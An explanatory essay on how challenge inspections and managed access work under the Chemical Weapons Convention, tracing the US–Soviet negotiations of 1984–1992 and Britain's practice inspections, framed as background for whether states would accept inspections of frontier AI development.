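# Why states accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and whether they would for frontier AI

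## What the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors do

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires states that hold them to destroy them. It opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997, and 193 states have joined it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, sends inspectors to check that members comply. They routinely visit weapons depots and commercial chemical plants. Any member may also ask the OPCW for a short-notice inspection of any place on another member's territory.

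Governments normally control who enters their territory and military bases, and they rarely let foreigners near their military secrets. Yet nearly every government has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets foreign inspectors enter their countries and come close to those secrets. Their reasons for joining bear on whether states would accept inspections of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and the development work that produces them), since any agreement to limit it would need some way to check what developers do. The powers that states granted inspectors in 1993 are narrower, and come with more conditions, than a one-line description suggests.

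### Duties, lists and organs

The OPCW's official text of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* commits each member never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, never to make military preparations to use them, and never to help anyone else do so. Each member must also destroy its existing chemical weapons and the factories that made them. The treaty set a deadline for this of ten years from its entry into force.

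Whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends on its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts, as do the precursors used to make it, unless the holder intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against gas, and holds types and quantities that fit that use. Phosgene is therefore lawful in a plastics factory but not when it is destined for shells. Because finding a chemical often doesn't show whether it is a weapon, inspectors have to ask what it is for, which involves checking production records and stores and talking to staff.

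The treaty also lists chemicals in three schedules so that routine checks have definite targets. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as mustard gas and the nerve agents sarin and VX. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, such as thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers those that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide.

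Three organs run the OPCW. All member states sit in the Conference of the States Parties, which meets every year. The Conference elects the 41 members of the Executive Council for two-year terms: nine from Africa, nine from Asia, seven from Latin America and the Caribbean, five from Eastern Europe, ten from "Western European and other States", and one that rotates between Asia and Latin America. In each region, some of the seats go, as a rule, to the states with the largest chemical industries. The Technical Secretariat employs the permanent staff, including the inspectors. Its head, the Director-General, may serve at most two four-year terms, and its staff may not take instructions from any government.

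### Routine and challenge inspections

Each member state must declare its chemical weapons, its weapons factories and the plants that handle scheduled chemicals above set quantities, and it must update its industrial declarations every year. Inspectors make routine visits to declared sites to check that the declarations are accurate, and a visit does not imply an accusation. The Secretariat selects plants so that operators cannot predict when they will be inspected. A Schedule 2 plant gets at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection, which may last up to 96 hours. A Schedule 3 plant gets at least 120 hours' notice, and the inspection may last up to 24 hours. Neither kind of plant has to accept more than two routine inspections a year. Inspectors concentrate on the declared plant and its feed lines, storage and waste areas, and look above all for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals.

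Under Article IX, any member may request a challenge inspection of "any facility or location" on another member's territory, or any other place under its control, declared or not, for the sole purpose of clearing up questions about possible violations. The inspected state has no right to refuse. According to *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002), the proceedings of an expert workshop, this power was meant to deter states from making weapons at undeclared sites that routine inspectors never see. No state has yet requested a challenge inspection.

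A member may ask another to explain a doubtful matter, and the other must answer within ten days. The treaty urges members to do this before they request an inspection but does not require it. According to Tucker, many governments would be deeply insulted by an inspection request made without prior talks, but talks could warn a violator in time to clear away the evidence.

### A challenge inspection, step by step

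The procedure for challenge inspections is partly in Article IX but mostly in Part X of the Verification Annex, the treaty's long appendix on inspection. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site publishes Part X separately as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

A state that wants another state inspected sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. The request must name the state to inspect, the point of entry (usually an airport), the size and type of the site, and the observer the requesting state wants to send. It must also say which provisions the other state may have broken, in what circumstances, and what information led to the suspicion. The treaty sets no standard of proof. To keep some surprise, the requesting state can give the site's location after the first request, provided that the Director-General can pass it on in time.

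A challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. The Council can do so only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and only by a three-quarters majority of all its members, which is 31 of 41. Neither the requesting nor the inspected state may take part, but the threshold stays at 31. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them vote against blocking it, abstain or are absent. The group of Western European and other states alone holds ten seats. Tucker judges a vote to block an inspection "extremely unlikely".

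The Director-General must notify the inspected state of the inspection and its location at least 12 hours before the team's planned arrival at the point of entry. The team may not include nationals of the requesting or inspected state. A government can strike individual inspectors off the list that the Secretariat circulates in advance, but it cannot object to anyone on the team once it has notice of an inspection.

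On arrival, the two sides settle the perimeter, the boundary of the area that the inspection covers. The requesting state has already proposed one, which must run at least ten metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. The inspected state has 24 hours from the team's arrival to propose an alternative. The alternative must contain the whole requested area, so the inspected state can enlarge the area but cannot exclude a building from it. The workshop's participants noted that a larger area keeps inspectors farther from sensitive buildings while they wait outside, and gives a violator more places to hide things.

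Talks about the perimeter at the point of entry end after 24 hours, even without agreement, and the inspected state must get the team to the site within 36 hours of the team's arrival at the point of entry. The two sides can negotiate at the site for up to 72 more hours, after which the inspected state's proposed perimeter becomes final. A state can therefore get its preferred perimeter by stalling, but it must still begin giving access inside the originally requested one no later than 108 hours after the team arrives at the point of entry.

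The timetable is much shorter at a declared plant. The inspected state must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours, and may then delay the inspectors for a briefing of no more than three hours.

A delay of four and a half days gives a violator time to move things off the site. To partly address this, Part X requires the inspected state to start recording all vehicles that leave the site within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country. According to Tucker, the OPCW considers this self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility". The inspectors take over once they reach the perimeter. They may log, photograph and film the traffic, examine outgoing vehicles subject to the state's right to protect secrets, and take air, soil and effluent samples in a band up to 50 metres wide around the site. They may not search people, private cars leaving the site or anything entering it, so an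 employee could drive out with a box of documents.

Once inspectors gain access, they have 84 hours, which can be extended only if the inspected state agrees. The treaty excludes briefings before and after the work from this limit, but nights count. Tucker describes a team working around the clock in shifts, with each inspector spending eight hours a day on inspection, eight on reports and support, and eight at rest. Because chemical analysis is slow, the Secretariat expected to collect and process no more than about seven samples on site in that time. Inspectors therefore have to choose carefully where to sample, and they depend on the requesting state's information to do so.

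The requesting state may send one observer, who can be a national of that state or of another. The observer may go to the perimeter with the team, stay in touch with the requesting state's embassy and make recommendations, which the inspectors are free to ignore. But the inspected state decides how much access to the site the observer gets. It may refuse the observer entirely, though the final report must then record the refusal. One of its worries is that an observer does not owe the same duty of confidentiality as an inspector. In a British rehearsal, the person playing the observer carried a list of intelligence to collect. The hosts shut him in a small room for the whole inspection, and he called a press conference to accuse them of concealment.

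The team sends the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base. The inspected state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection's end, and can ask the Secretariat not to circulate confidential material unrelated to chemical weapons. The report contains the team's factual findings and an assessment of how much access and cooperation the team received. The Executive Council then judges whether a violation has occurred, whether the request lay within the treaty's scope, and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If the state abused that right, the Council can consider charging it part of the cost. If there was a violation, the Council can demand a remedy and, in grave cases, take the matter to the United Nations Security Council.

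### The timetable in a fictional case

The workshop that Tucker reports took place in Washington in May 2002, under the Monterey Institute of International Studies. Twenty-eight experts from eight countries worked through an invented case. In it, the United States suspects the Democratic Independent Republic of Erehwon (D.I.R.E.) of making nerve agents at the Chamberlain Facility, an undeclared chemical complex with about 50 structures. Its evidence is an American paediatrician's account of what a chemical worker told her, an intercepted telephone call and infrared images. The Secretariat decides to send 30 inspectors.

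| Step | Limit in the treaty | Monterey scenario, July 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Request delivered | none | Monday 1 July, 7:45 a.m. |
| Council's chance to stop it ends | 12 hours after it receives the request | Monday, 7:45 p.m. |
| Notice to the inspected state | at least 12 hours before planned arrival | Tuesday 2 July, 4:00 a.m. |
| First inspectors land | as soon as possible | Tuesday, 5:00 p.m. |
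| Perimeter talks at the point of entry end | 24 hours after landing | Wednesday 3 July, 9:00 p.m. (28 hours) |
| Team reaches the site | 36 hours after landing | Thursday 4 July, 2:00 a.m. (33 hours) |
| Access inside the perimeter | 108 hours after landing | Sunday 7 July, 5:00 a.m. |
| Inspection ends | 84 hours after access | Wednesday 10 July, 5:00 p.m. |

In the D.I.R.E. scenario, the first inspector enters the perimeter five days and 21 hours after the request, and 121 hours after the Director-General's notice. The second figure is close to the treaty's minimum of five days, which consists of 12 hours' notice and 108 hours of delay. The treaty does not limit the inspectors' travel time before the 108 hours begin, so a shortage of flights can add more. In the scenario, only four inspectors get seats on the first day, and the 108 hours run from their landing.

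The scenario's negotiations at the airport last four hours longer than the treaty allows, because D.I.R.E. won't accept the boundary until the advance team's colleagues and equipment have all arrived and passed inspection. D.I.R.E. settles the boundary by Wednesday night and finishes its briefing before dawn on Thursday, but still keeps the inspectors outside until Sunday. Whether it may do so is disputed. Part X calls for access "as soon as possible" and sets 108 hours as the outer limit, but the US Department of Defense regards the full period as an absolute right, a reading that Tucker describes as controversial. The Department's case looks weak on the ordinary meaning of the words, but inspectors have no means of making a state move faster.

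The 108-hour limit applies to the area as a whole. The two sides negotiate how much inspectors see of each building, so access to the most important one can take longer. In the scenario, the team asks to see the research laboratory on Tuesday 9 July, eight days after the inspection was requested, and D.I.R.E. officials let it into only five of the 15 rooms.

### Managed access

That episode depends on managed access, the rules that let an inspected state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons while still answering the inspectors' question. Part X lists some of the permitted measures. The state may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover displays, stores and equipment, and log off computers. It may restrict chemical analysis to checking for scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products. It may ask inspectors to choose a given number or share of buildings or rooms at random instead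 of seeing them all, and in exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. Inspectors must use only the methods needed to clarify the concern, begin with the least intrusive, and discard any material that proves irrelevant.

Each of these measures comes with an obligation. If a state covers an object or closes a room, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that the object or room is unrelated to the suspected violation, for instance by lifting part of the cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. If it gives less than full access, it must offer another way to clear up the concern. It may not use these protections to hide a breach of the treaty.

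How much inspectors can learn under these rules depends on the technique. Choosing spaces at random works when they look alike and serve one purpose, as in a row of storage bunkers, because finding nothing in some of them is evidence about the rest. It makes little sense in a laboratory where every room may differ, and participants at the Monterey workshop thought that D.I.R.E. had probably misused it. Several of them would have had the inspectors walk through the whole building with the doors open and then pick five rooms. Chemical sampling can also reveal little. The inspectors' software can blind results at five levels, and the strictest reports only whether a Schedule 1 chemical is present, without naming it. The chemist then cannot tell a true match from a partial one or even be sure that the machine is working. In the scenario, D.I.R.E. also refuses a sample from suspicious drums and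 offers treated waste water instead, which contains nothing of interest. The team leaves with unresolved doubts, and D.I.R.E. demands compensation.

Paragraph 41 of Part X requires the inspected state to allow as much access as it can, taking into account its constitutional obligations on property rights and on searches and seizures. It also lets that state take the measures it needs to protect national security. The constitutional allowance matters most where the law protects private premises from official searches. In the United States, if an owner refuses entry, the government must obtain a warrant that specifies the place and purpose, and a site with three unwilling owners needs three warrants. According to Tucker, most other member states have passed laws that require no magistrate's warrant.

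A government might find a constitutional objection to anything, but the treaty limits its use of the clause in two ways. The state may not use the clause to conceal a violation, and if it relies on the clause, it must still give the inspectors another way to resolve their concern. However, the treaty gives no one the power to overrule the inspected state on the spot. The inspectors can argue, and then describe the refusal in their report. A violator might well prefer a refusal on the record. The workshop's participants expected such a state to keep inspectors out of a room full of chemical shells, because a refusal would do it less political damage than discovery.

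### What a state gives up

A sovereignty cost is the control over its territory, secrets or decisions that a state gives up by accepting an agreement. The Convention imposes all three kinds, and a clause limits each.

Inspections require a government to admit foreign officials to places it would otherwise close to them. Paragraph 57 of Part X limits this access to 84 hours unless the host agrees to more, and the perimeter confines the team to an area that the requesting state had to specify. Article IX, paragraph 11(c) gives the host the right to protect sensitive installations and confidential data unrelated to the treaty, and the managed access rules set out specific measures for doing so.

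Members also give up some control over decisions, though this is harder to see. A member cannot refuse a challenge inspection, cannot vote on one aimed at itself, and under Article XXII cannot attach reservations to the treaty's articles. The main limit on these obligations is Article XVI, which lets a state withdraw if extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Withdrawal takes 90 days' notice, so a government cannot lawfully leave in time to avoid an inspection it has just learned of. Article XV protects members against future demands. An amendment fails if a single member votes against it, and the quicker procedure for technical changes does not cover Part X, which contains the challenge inspection rules, so a majority cannot tighten those rules over one government's objection.

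## The United States and the Soviet Union on inspection, 1984–1992

The rule that no member may refuse a challenge inspection began as an American proposal in 1984, which the Soviet Union rejected for three years. By 1991 the Soviet Union had accepted mandatory inspections and the United States wanted some right to refuse them. The two countries held the world's largest stocks of chemical weapons, so a ban without either of them would have achieved little. They negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament, a forum of about 40 states in Geneva that decides by consensus, so either could block a text it disliked.

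### Bush's "open invitation"

On 18 April 1984 Vice-President George Bush presented an American draft treaty to the Conference, which circulated it as document CD/500. Soviet negotiators had walked out of two sets of nuclear arms talks five months earlier, and Bush used part of his speech to ask them to come back.

His draft banned the possession, production and transfer of chemical weapons. Its new element was a form of inspection he called the "open invitation". According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984), he offered to accept a "mutual obligation" with the treaty's other members. Each would let international inspectors into its military facilities, and any facility its government owned or controlled, at short notice.

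Bush's argument began with how easily a state can hide chemical weapons. The shells look much like ordinary shells, and a plant that makes nerve agent looks much like one that makes commercial chemicals. Before a state gives up its own weapons, it needs to know that the others have destroyed all the stocks and factories they declared, and that they declared everything. Inspectors can watch the destruction at declared sites, and Bush welcomed a recent Soviet offer to consider stationing international teams permanently where stockpiles were to be destroyed. But those teams would not find weapons hidden in an undeclared bunker. Bush called undeclared sites "our most formidable challenge". He argued that if inspectors could reach any government site quickly, the constant risk of detection would deter cheating.

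He acknowledged to the delegates that all governments have secrets, but said the United States was "willing to pay the price" of openness. The proposal went far beyond what the United States would have offered a few years earlier. In the same speech, he said the country was preparing for the possibility that it would have to make modern chemical weapons if the talks produced no ban. The Reagan administration was asking Congress to pay for binary weapons, which keep two less toxic chemicals apart until the shell is in flight.

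### The Soviet objections

Viktor Issraelyan, the chief Soviet negotiator, spoke straight after Bush. He promised to study the draft and argued that the right methods of verification depend on what a treaty bans. For chemical weapons, he listed several that Moscow could accept, including permanent international inspection of some activities and "challenge" inspections. The Soviet idea of a challenge seems to have been weaker than the American one. The Soviet working paper *Proposal concerning the content of the provision of the future convention* (1984) dealt with how a state would consider a request to inspect it, and Moscow did not accept mandatory challenge inspections until 1987.

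Issraelyan also accused the United States and Britain of demanding more discussion of how to verify a nuclear test ban while blocking negotiations on the ban itself. Tass, the official Soviet news agency, soon made a similar charge about the chemical draft, according to a Reuters story in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, *U.S. plan magnifies checks* (1984). Tass said Washington was exaggerating the role of verification at the expense of scrapping weapons, and knew that Moscow could not accept the plan.

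Tass also complained that the plan was unequal. It would open every Soviet chemical plant to inspection at short notice, because the state owned them all, but not the privately owned plants that made up most of the American industry. A Soviet booklet of the same year, *To Ban Chemical Weapons* (Marxists Internet Archive), objected that the American draft gave inspectors automatic and "unhindered" access within 24 hours, without giving a reason, but only to sites that a government owned or controlled. According to the booklet, a journalist at a Washington press conference on 19 April asked whether the rule would cover all Soviet facilities but not the factories of a private American chemical company, and the State Department's spokesman gave no coherent answer. The booklet added that non-aligned and Western states with nationalised industries would face the same problem.

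The complaint was accurate about short-notice inspections, since Bush had confined them to military and government sites. But the booklet went too far when it claimed that private American facilities would escape control altogether. It also complained that the draft provided for systematic visits to chemical plants working for peaceful purposes, which could hardly have excluded private plants. Still, exempting private plants from short-notice inspections left a serious gap by Bush's own reasoning, because a state can hide weapons production in an ordinary commercial plant. Douglas Feith, a Defense Department official, told American lawmakers in 1984 that insecticide factories had served as cover in Iraq, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *As US, Soviets talk, chemical weapons 'club' grows*. An American negotiator could have replied that a private firm making weapons for the state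 would count as government-controlled, but inspectors would then have had to establish who controlled a plant before they could enter it.

In July 1984 Issraelyan formally rejected the draft, which he thought had created "a number of major and hopeless tangles". According to *Soviets dash U.S. chemical ban hopes* (1984), a Reuters story in The Press, he thought a treaty might be further away than six months or a year before. Louis Fields, the chief American delegate, had complained that the Soviets rejected American ideas on verification without offering any of their own. American sources suspected that Moscow did not want to give President Reagan a success in an election year.

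Charles Floweree, a former American representative at the Conference, told the Monitor that other countries besides the Soviet Union would find the plan's inspections hard to accept. American intelligence agencies and the armed services were uneasy too, because they did not want Soviet agents looking around American facilities.

For the next two years the Soviets would not even reveal what chemical weapons they had. In July 1986 the American delegation published a 53-page Army document with details of the US stockpile and challenged Moscow to do the same. Issraelyan refused at once, according to the Los Angeles Times's *U.S. Declassifies Details on Its Chemical Weapons, Challenges Soviets to Do Same*. The Soviet government did not admit to having chemical weapons until 1987.

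### Moscow accepts mandatory inspection

The Soviet position on chemical inspections changed as part of a wider turn in policy under Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. In early 1987 the superpowers were negotiating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which was to ban their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. That March the United States proposed strict checks, including permanently stationing officials in each other's countries, according to the Los Angeles Times's *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*. Earlier Soviet governments had adamantly refused on-site inspection, but Gorbachev agreed to it.

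Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2019) show some of the Soviet reasoning. In a memorandum of 25 February 1987, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to separate the missile treaty from the other arms talks. His main reasons concerned American politics. The Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, and Yakovlev thought that only a major new Soviet initiative could produce an agreement before Reagan left office. He also feared that the resumption of Soviet nuclear tests would damage the image of Gorbachev's reforms in Europe, and he implied that concessions would not harm Soviet security. In April Gorbachev offered the American Secretary of State, George Shultz, more extensive inspection than the Americans were ready for. By May, Gorbachev had also put chemical weapons on the agenda in his notes for a first meeting with Reagan in Washington.

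Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, presented the new policy to the Conference on Disarmament on 6 August 1987. According to the conference's *Acta definitiva de la 428a. sesión plenaria* (1987), the Spanish-language record, he said that his delegation would now negotiate on the basis that the treaty had to include mandatory challenge inspections, with no right to refuse them. He attributed this to "new political thinking", Gorbachev's name for a foreign policy built on the common security of all states. He said Soviet foreign policy could not be separated from the restructuring and openness under way at home.

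In the same speech, Shevardnadze discussed the missile treaty at length, calling for exchanges of data, on-site inspections to check them and constant monitoring of the missiles' destruction. He also wanted access to American and Soviet bases in third countries, where either side might hide missiles. He said the Soviet Union was opening its territory to inspection and that complete trust required complete reciprocity. He cited the 1986 Stockholm agreement, in which European states, the United States and Canada allowed inspections of military exercises, as an example of this reciprocity. Once the Soviet government had accepted foreign inspectors at its missile sites, it had less reason to keep them out of its chemical depots.

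He also invited the negotiators to the military base at Shikhany to see Soviet chemical munitions and a mobile unit for destroying them, and promised a later visit to a destruction plant under construction near Chapayevsk. These visits could show whether the new policy was real. That autumn foreign diplomats made a weekend tour, apparently the visit he had promised. Afterwards the commander of the Soviet chemical troops, Vladimir Pikalov, complained that American plans for binary weapons could "torpedo" the talks, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Soviets See New U.S. Chemical Arms as Threat*. Congress had by then approved limited production from 1 December, the first American production since 1969. The Los Angeles Times's *U.S., Soviets Move Toward Pact to Ban Chemical Arms* reported that Soviet scientists had also agreed to visit an Army chemical depot in Utah. Moscow had declined a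 similar invitation in 1983 because it did not want to reciprocate.

### The American reaction

The American delegation in Geneva responded cautiously to Shevardnadze's offer. A spokesman said it was studying the offer with interest, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ARMS CONTROL. New Soviet proposals on chemical weapons and arms in space*, which described the earlier Soviet refusal of mandatory inspection as one of the chief obstacles to a ban. Clearer evidence of American surprise comes from the missile talks. In the National Security Archive's account, the Soviets astonished the Americans by accepting a March 1987 American proposal for inspections at "any time and place". By then Western governments had begun to find such agreement awkward, and Time's *Now Super Zero* called Gorbachev "the man who keeps saying yes".

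Washington then weakened its own demands for the missile treaty. It had asked for challenge inspections of factories and missile sites at 24 hours' notice. Time reported in September 1987 that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies resisted because they feared that the Soviets might agree. Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association, a private group, told the magazine that nobody had thought seriously about what would happen if Soviet inspectors used the same rights in the United States. A Pentagon official said that the idea of them "tramping through" a missile factory "drove our people up the wall". American negotiators cut the challenge inspections back to a few facilities, and Time listed Shevardnadze's chemical offer among the reasons. The administration gave a reasonable but partial explanation, that the Soviets had agreed to give up every missile of the type worldwide, so no factories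 or launch sites would be left in operation to inspect.

In the chemical talks, the 1984 principle survived for the time being. In December 1987 the Federation of American Scientists wrote that the projected treaty allowed challenge inspections within 48 hours, without a right of refusal. The U.S. Department of State's *Chemical Weapons (CW)* (1988), a November briefing paper, described Bush's draft as still the basis for negotiations and credited the Soviets with a more constructive attitude. But the American government had not decided how such inspections should work on its own territory. According to a paper from around 1990 in the Meselson Archive, the administration of President Bush, who had presented the idea in Geneva, still had no specific negotiating position after "prolonged review", and progress on challenge inspection was "essentially nil" as a result.

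### The American retreat of 1991

In May 1991 Bush called for a finished treaty within a year and gave up two other American positions, on keeping a small chemical stockpile and on retaliating in kind. Challenge inspection remained the main obstacle. The United States had not officially abandoned "anywhere, anytime" inspection, but The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer* reported signs that it was moving towards managed access, then a British proposal.

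The United States soon presented its new position in Geneva as a joint plan with Britain, Japan and Australia. Colonel James Covington headed the chemical weapons negotiations branch of the Joint Staff, which serves the heads of the American armed services. Covington (1991) explained the plan to fellow officers, first asking them to imagine international inspectors arriving at a unit's ammunition store and demanding proof that it held no chemical weapons.

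Under the four-state plan, an inspection request would have to name the suspected violation and its location, and propose a perimeter. The two sides would first agree on a provisional perimeter. They could then negotiate for up to six and a half days over a final perimeter and an inspection plan for the site, and the plan would strictly limit where inspectors could go inside. Commanders could hide or remove sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. The inspected state would have the final say on what inspectors saw, but if it closed an area, it would have to offer another way to answer their concern. A state could challenge any place at any time, but the plan preserved "some right of refusal". Covington did not specify when a state could use it.

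Other delegations called the plan the work of the "Gang of Four". Its most vocal critics in Geneva were France and Germany, two American allies that wanted more intrusive inspections. Other critics thought the plan would make verification impossible and leave the world with another treaty like the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. China and the non-aligned states supported the plan, which Covington called surprising. Covington did not give their reasons, but they may have worried more about powerful states learning their secrets than about being unable to inspect others.

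Covington openly defended the plan as giving priority to protecting national security. He also denied that it was much of a reversal. He argued that the phrase "anywhere, any time, with no right of refusal" had become attached to the American position although it went "well beyond the original U.S. intent". The 1984 record contradicts him on timing and access. In National Security Decision Directive 136, Reagan had decided to propose "an anywhere-anytime challenge inspection regime", and the White House text applied it to all military and government sites. Covington himself described the 1984 draft as giving "unimpeded access" to places under government control. He was right only that the Americans had never meant "anywhere" to include private property.

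### Two readings of the 1984 offer

The retreat gave new weight to the Soviet accusation that Washington had made its offer expecting it to be refused. According to the booklet, the Reagan administration wanted the talks to fail so that it could tell Congress there was no alternative to new chemical weapons.

Some later events fit this reading. Supporters of rearmament did use the failure of negotiations as an argument. *The Moral High Ground of Chemical Weapons Has Been a Loser* (1986), from the Association of the United States Army, blamed Soviet unwillingness for two decades of failed attempts to deal with chemical weapons through talks and American restraint. In the missile negotiations, according to Time, some American hard-liners had seen strict inspection as a way to make the Soviets reject a treaty. When Moscow accepted, Washington asked for less. But this evidence of intent comes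 from missile talks three years after the chemical draft, which other people may have shaped. The argument's usefulness to supporters of binary weapons in 1986 also doesn't show why Reagan approved the draft in 1984.

Internal government papers give better evidence that the offer was more than propaganda. An interdepartmental group prepared the draft through the administration's normal process, and officials arranged a meeting for 29 March to review it, according to the National Security Council's *NSC Meeting on Chemical Weapons (CW) Arms Control* (1984). In his directive, Reagan told officials that the United States would have to take the lead in promoting "bold, sound verification procedures" if a ban was to serve its interests. A covering memorandum, the White House's *U.S. Initiative to Ban Chemical Weapons* (1984), shows that the directive went to the Vice-President and the heads of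 the main departments on 20 April, two days after Bush had spoken. The reason in these papers matches the public one. In remarks of 16 April that the White House (1984) published, Reagan blamed the failure of earlier agreements on their lack of "effective compliance provisions". He would have had little need to repeat this justification to his own cabinet if the offer had been only propaganda.

The directive leaves unclear what Reagan's advisers expected Moscow to do. It also set a condition that could have delayed a treaty even if Moscow had said yes. Before signing, Reagan wanted verification procedures in operation and an American-Soviet agreement that both sides' declarations of stocks and factories were accurate and complete. The administration may have wanted this because it feared hidden stockpiles or because it was in no hurry to sign.

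Both readings can be partly true. Reagan and Bush could believe that a ban needed such inspections while many of their officials expected the Soviets to refuse. This seems the best explanation, because it accounts for why the internal justification was consistent and why Washington still had no workable position six years later. As long as Moscow refused, Washington could demand unlimited access to government sites without deciding which of its own secrets it would expose. Soviet acceptance forced it to decide, which gave agencies with secrets to protect a much stronger reason to object. A state's demand for inspections is therefore weak evidence that it would accept them itself, at least while the other side is certain to refuse.

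The Soviet acceptance raises a similar doubt. By August 1987 the Soviets had seen Western governments grow uncomfortable when Gorbachev agreed to their demands, and Shevardnadze could have expected the same effect in the chemical talks. His speech committed his government to a principle, but the rules for access still had to be negotiated. However, the Soviets did accept real inspections under the missile treaty, and these began in 1988. Showing foreigners the munitions at Shikhany was also a large step for a government that until that year had not admitted to having chemical weapons.

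### The compromise of 1992

Covington expected that the United States might have to accept more intrusive inspections than the four-state plan allowed, and the final text did provide for them. The Conference concluded the treaty on 3 September 1992, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994). By then the Soviet Union had dissolved and Russia had taken its seat. In the table, the 24-hour limit for 1984 comes from the Soviet booklet, and the terms of the 1991 plan come from Covington.

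| | US draft, 1984 | Four-state plan, 1991 | Treaty, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | Military sites and sites that a government owns or controls | Any site, military or civilian, declared or not | Any site, public or private, declared or not |
| Delay | Access within 24 hours | Up to 6½ days of bargaining over access | Access inside the perimeter no later than 108 hours (4½ days) after the team lands; much sooner at declared plants |
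| Refusal | None | Some right of refusal | None for the inspected state; the Executive Council can stop an inspection by a three-quarters vote |
| Access inside | Unhindered | Inspected state has the final say; it must offer an alternative if it closes an area | Managed access; the state must allow as much as it can and offer an alternative if it closes an area |

The treaty kept the American rule of 1984 that a state cannot refuse an inspection, which the Soviets had accepted in 1987. It also removed the inequality Tass had complained about, because private American factories are as open to challenge inspections as Russian state enterprises. After inspectors arrive, the process mostly follows the 1991 plan, with negotiation over a perimeter and then managed access inside it. The delay is shorter than in that plan, by up to two days if both periods run from the team's arrival.

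The American demand for a right of refusal survived in part. Managed access lets an inspected state close particular rooms, so in practice a government keeps control over the places it cares about most, which is close to what the four states had asked for. It cannot keep inspectors off the site altogether, as it could have with a right to refuse the whole inspection.

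## Britain's practice inspections and managed access

The four-state plan of 1991 assumed that a government could let inspectors into a secret site and still keep its secrets. British officials had already tested this by staging six challenge inspections at their own government's sites, in a two-year programme that ended in 1990. At least two of these sites handled nuclear weapons or made parts for them. Britain therefore had some idea of how much the treaty would intrude on its sovereignty more than two years before it signed.

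### From proposal to rehearsal

Britain had argued for challenge inspections before Bush presented his draft. According to the United Kingdom's *Convention sur les armes chimiques* (1984), the French text of a paper from that February, routine visits to declared sites would not necessarily reveal a violation elsewhere, so a treaty also needed inspection by challenge. The proposed procedure was slow. Under the English text, which the Conference on Disarmament also circulated, a state that still had doubts after three months could ask for a special meeting of the committee overseeing the treaty.

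The British delegation put forward a further proposal in 1986. William Waldegrave, a Foreign Office minister, later told Parliament that the challenge inspection under discussion in Geneva was "largely drawn" from it, according to Hansard, the official record of debates. He was crediting his own government, and the American draft of 1984 had already proposed short-notice inspections without a right of refusal. He also admitted that much work remained on the procedures. Negotiators could agree that inspectors might go anywhere without knowing how an inspection of a nuclear weapons store would work.

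The Ministry of Defence and the Foreign Office tested this with practice inspections. Archie Hamilton, a defence minister, said in Hansard (1990) that the government wanted to find out whether it could demonstrate compliance while protecting its legitimate security interests, particularly at sensitive sites, and to draw lessons for the negotiations. Waldegrave had tabled an early paper on the work in Geneva on 15 June 1989. Hansard (1989) records him telling Parliament that, as far as the government knew, Britain was the first country to do such work. The delegation submitted its 25-page analysis of the results, the United Kingdom's *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), on 11 July 1990.

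### Inside a nuclear weapons store

Graham Cooper, the British delegation's technical adviser, explained the lessons to a wider audience that December in *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990). He warned that a request might name an ammunition depot, a missile assembly plant or a military command complex. If a site's existence was secret, a state could not plausibly deny that it existed once another state had asked to inspect it.

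According to Tucker, the inspection teams in the various national trials had roughly ten people each. One of the British inspectors was a nuclear scientist, which made it harder to hide the purpose of a nuclear building from the team.

The early inspections went badly. The hosts granted access only gradually, and the inspectors grew frustrated at having to argue for each room. Sometimes they won access to a building after a long argument and found it empty. They then became more suspicious and demanded more. Cooper concluded that obstruction defeated the host's purpose, because inspectors who trust their hosts leave sooner and have less time to pick up secrets.

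The British response was a procedure called Random Selective Access. At a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts stopped bargaining over each bunker and let the inspectors choose any 20 per cent to enter. The inspectors could not learn how many weapons the station held or what all the bunkers contained, but they had some assurance about the bunkers they did not enter, since the hosts could not have predicted which ones the inspectors would pick.

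Some of the chosen bunkers contained nuclear weapons. The inspectors waited outside while staff masked the features that would have given away secrets, and someone checked everyone who went in or out to make sure they removed nothing. The team did not have the portable instruments that later became available for examining a weapon without opening it. Cooper thought such instruments would have made it simple to show that the payloads were not chemical.

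The hosts used the same method at a site that designed and made nuclear weapon components. They divided its most sensitive building into about forty zones, whose boundaries did not always follow the walls, and let the inspectors enter up to 20 per cent of them. They subdivided some very sensitive zones and offered a choice of sub-zones. They also covered equipment, and considered each covered object or area too small to hide anything relevant to the treaty. According to Cooper, these measures prevented even the nuclear scientist from working out the building's purpose or the quantities and types of material in it.

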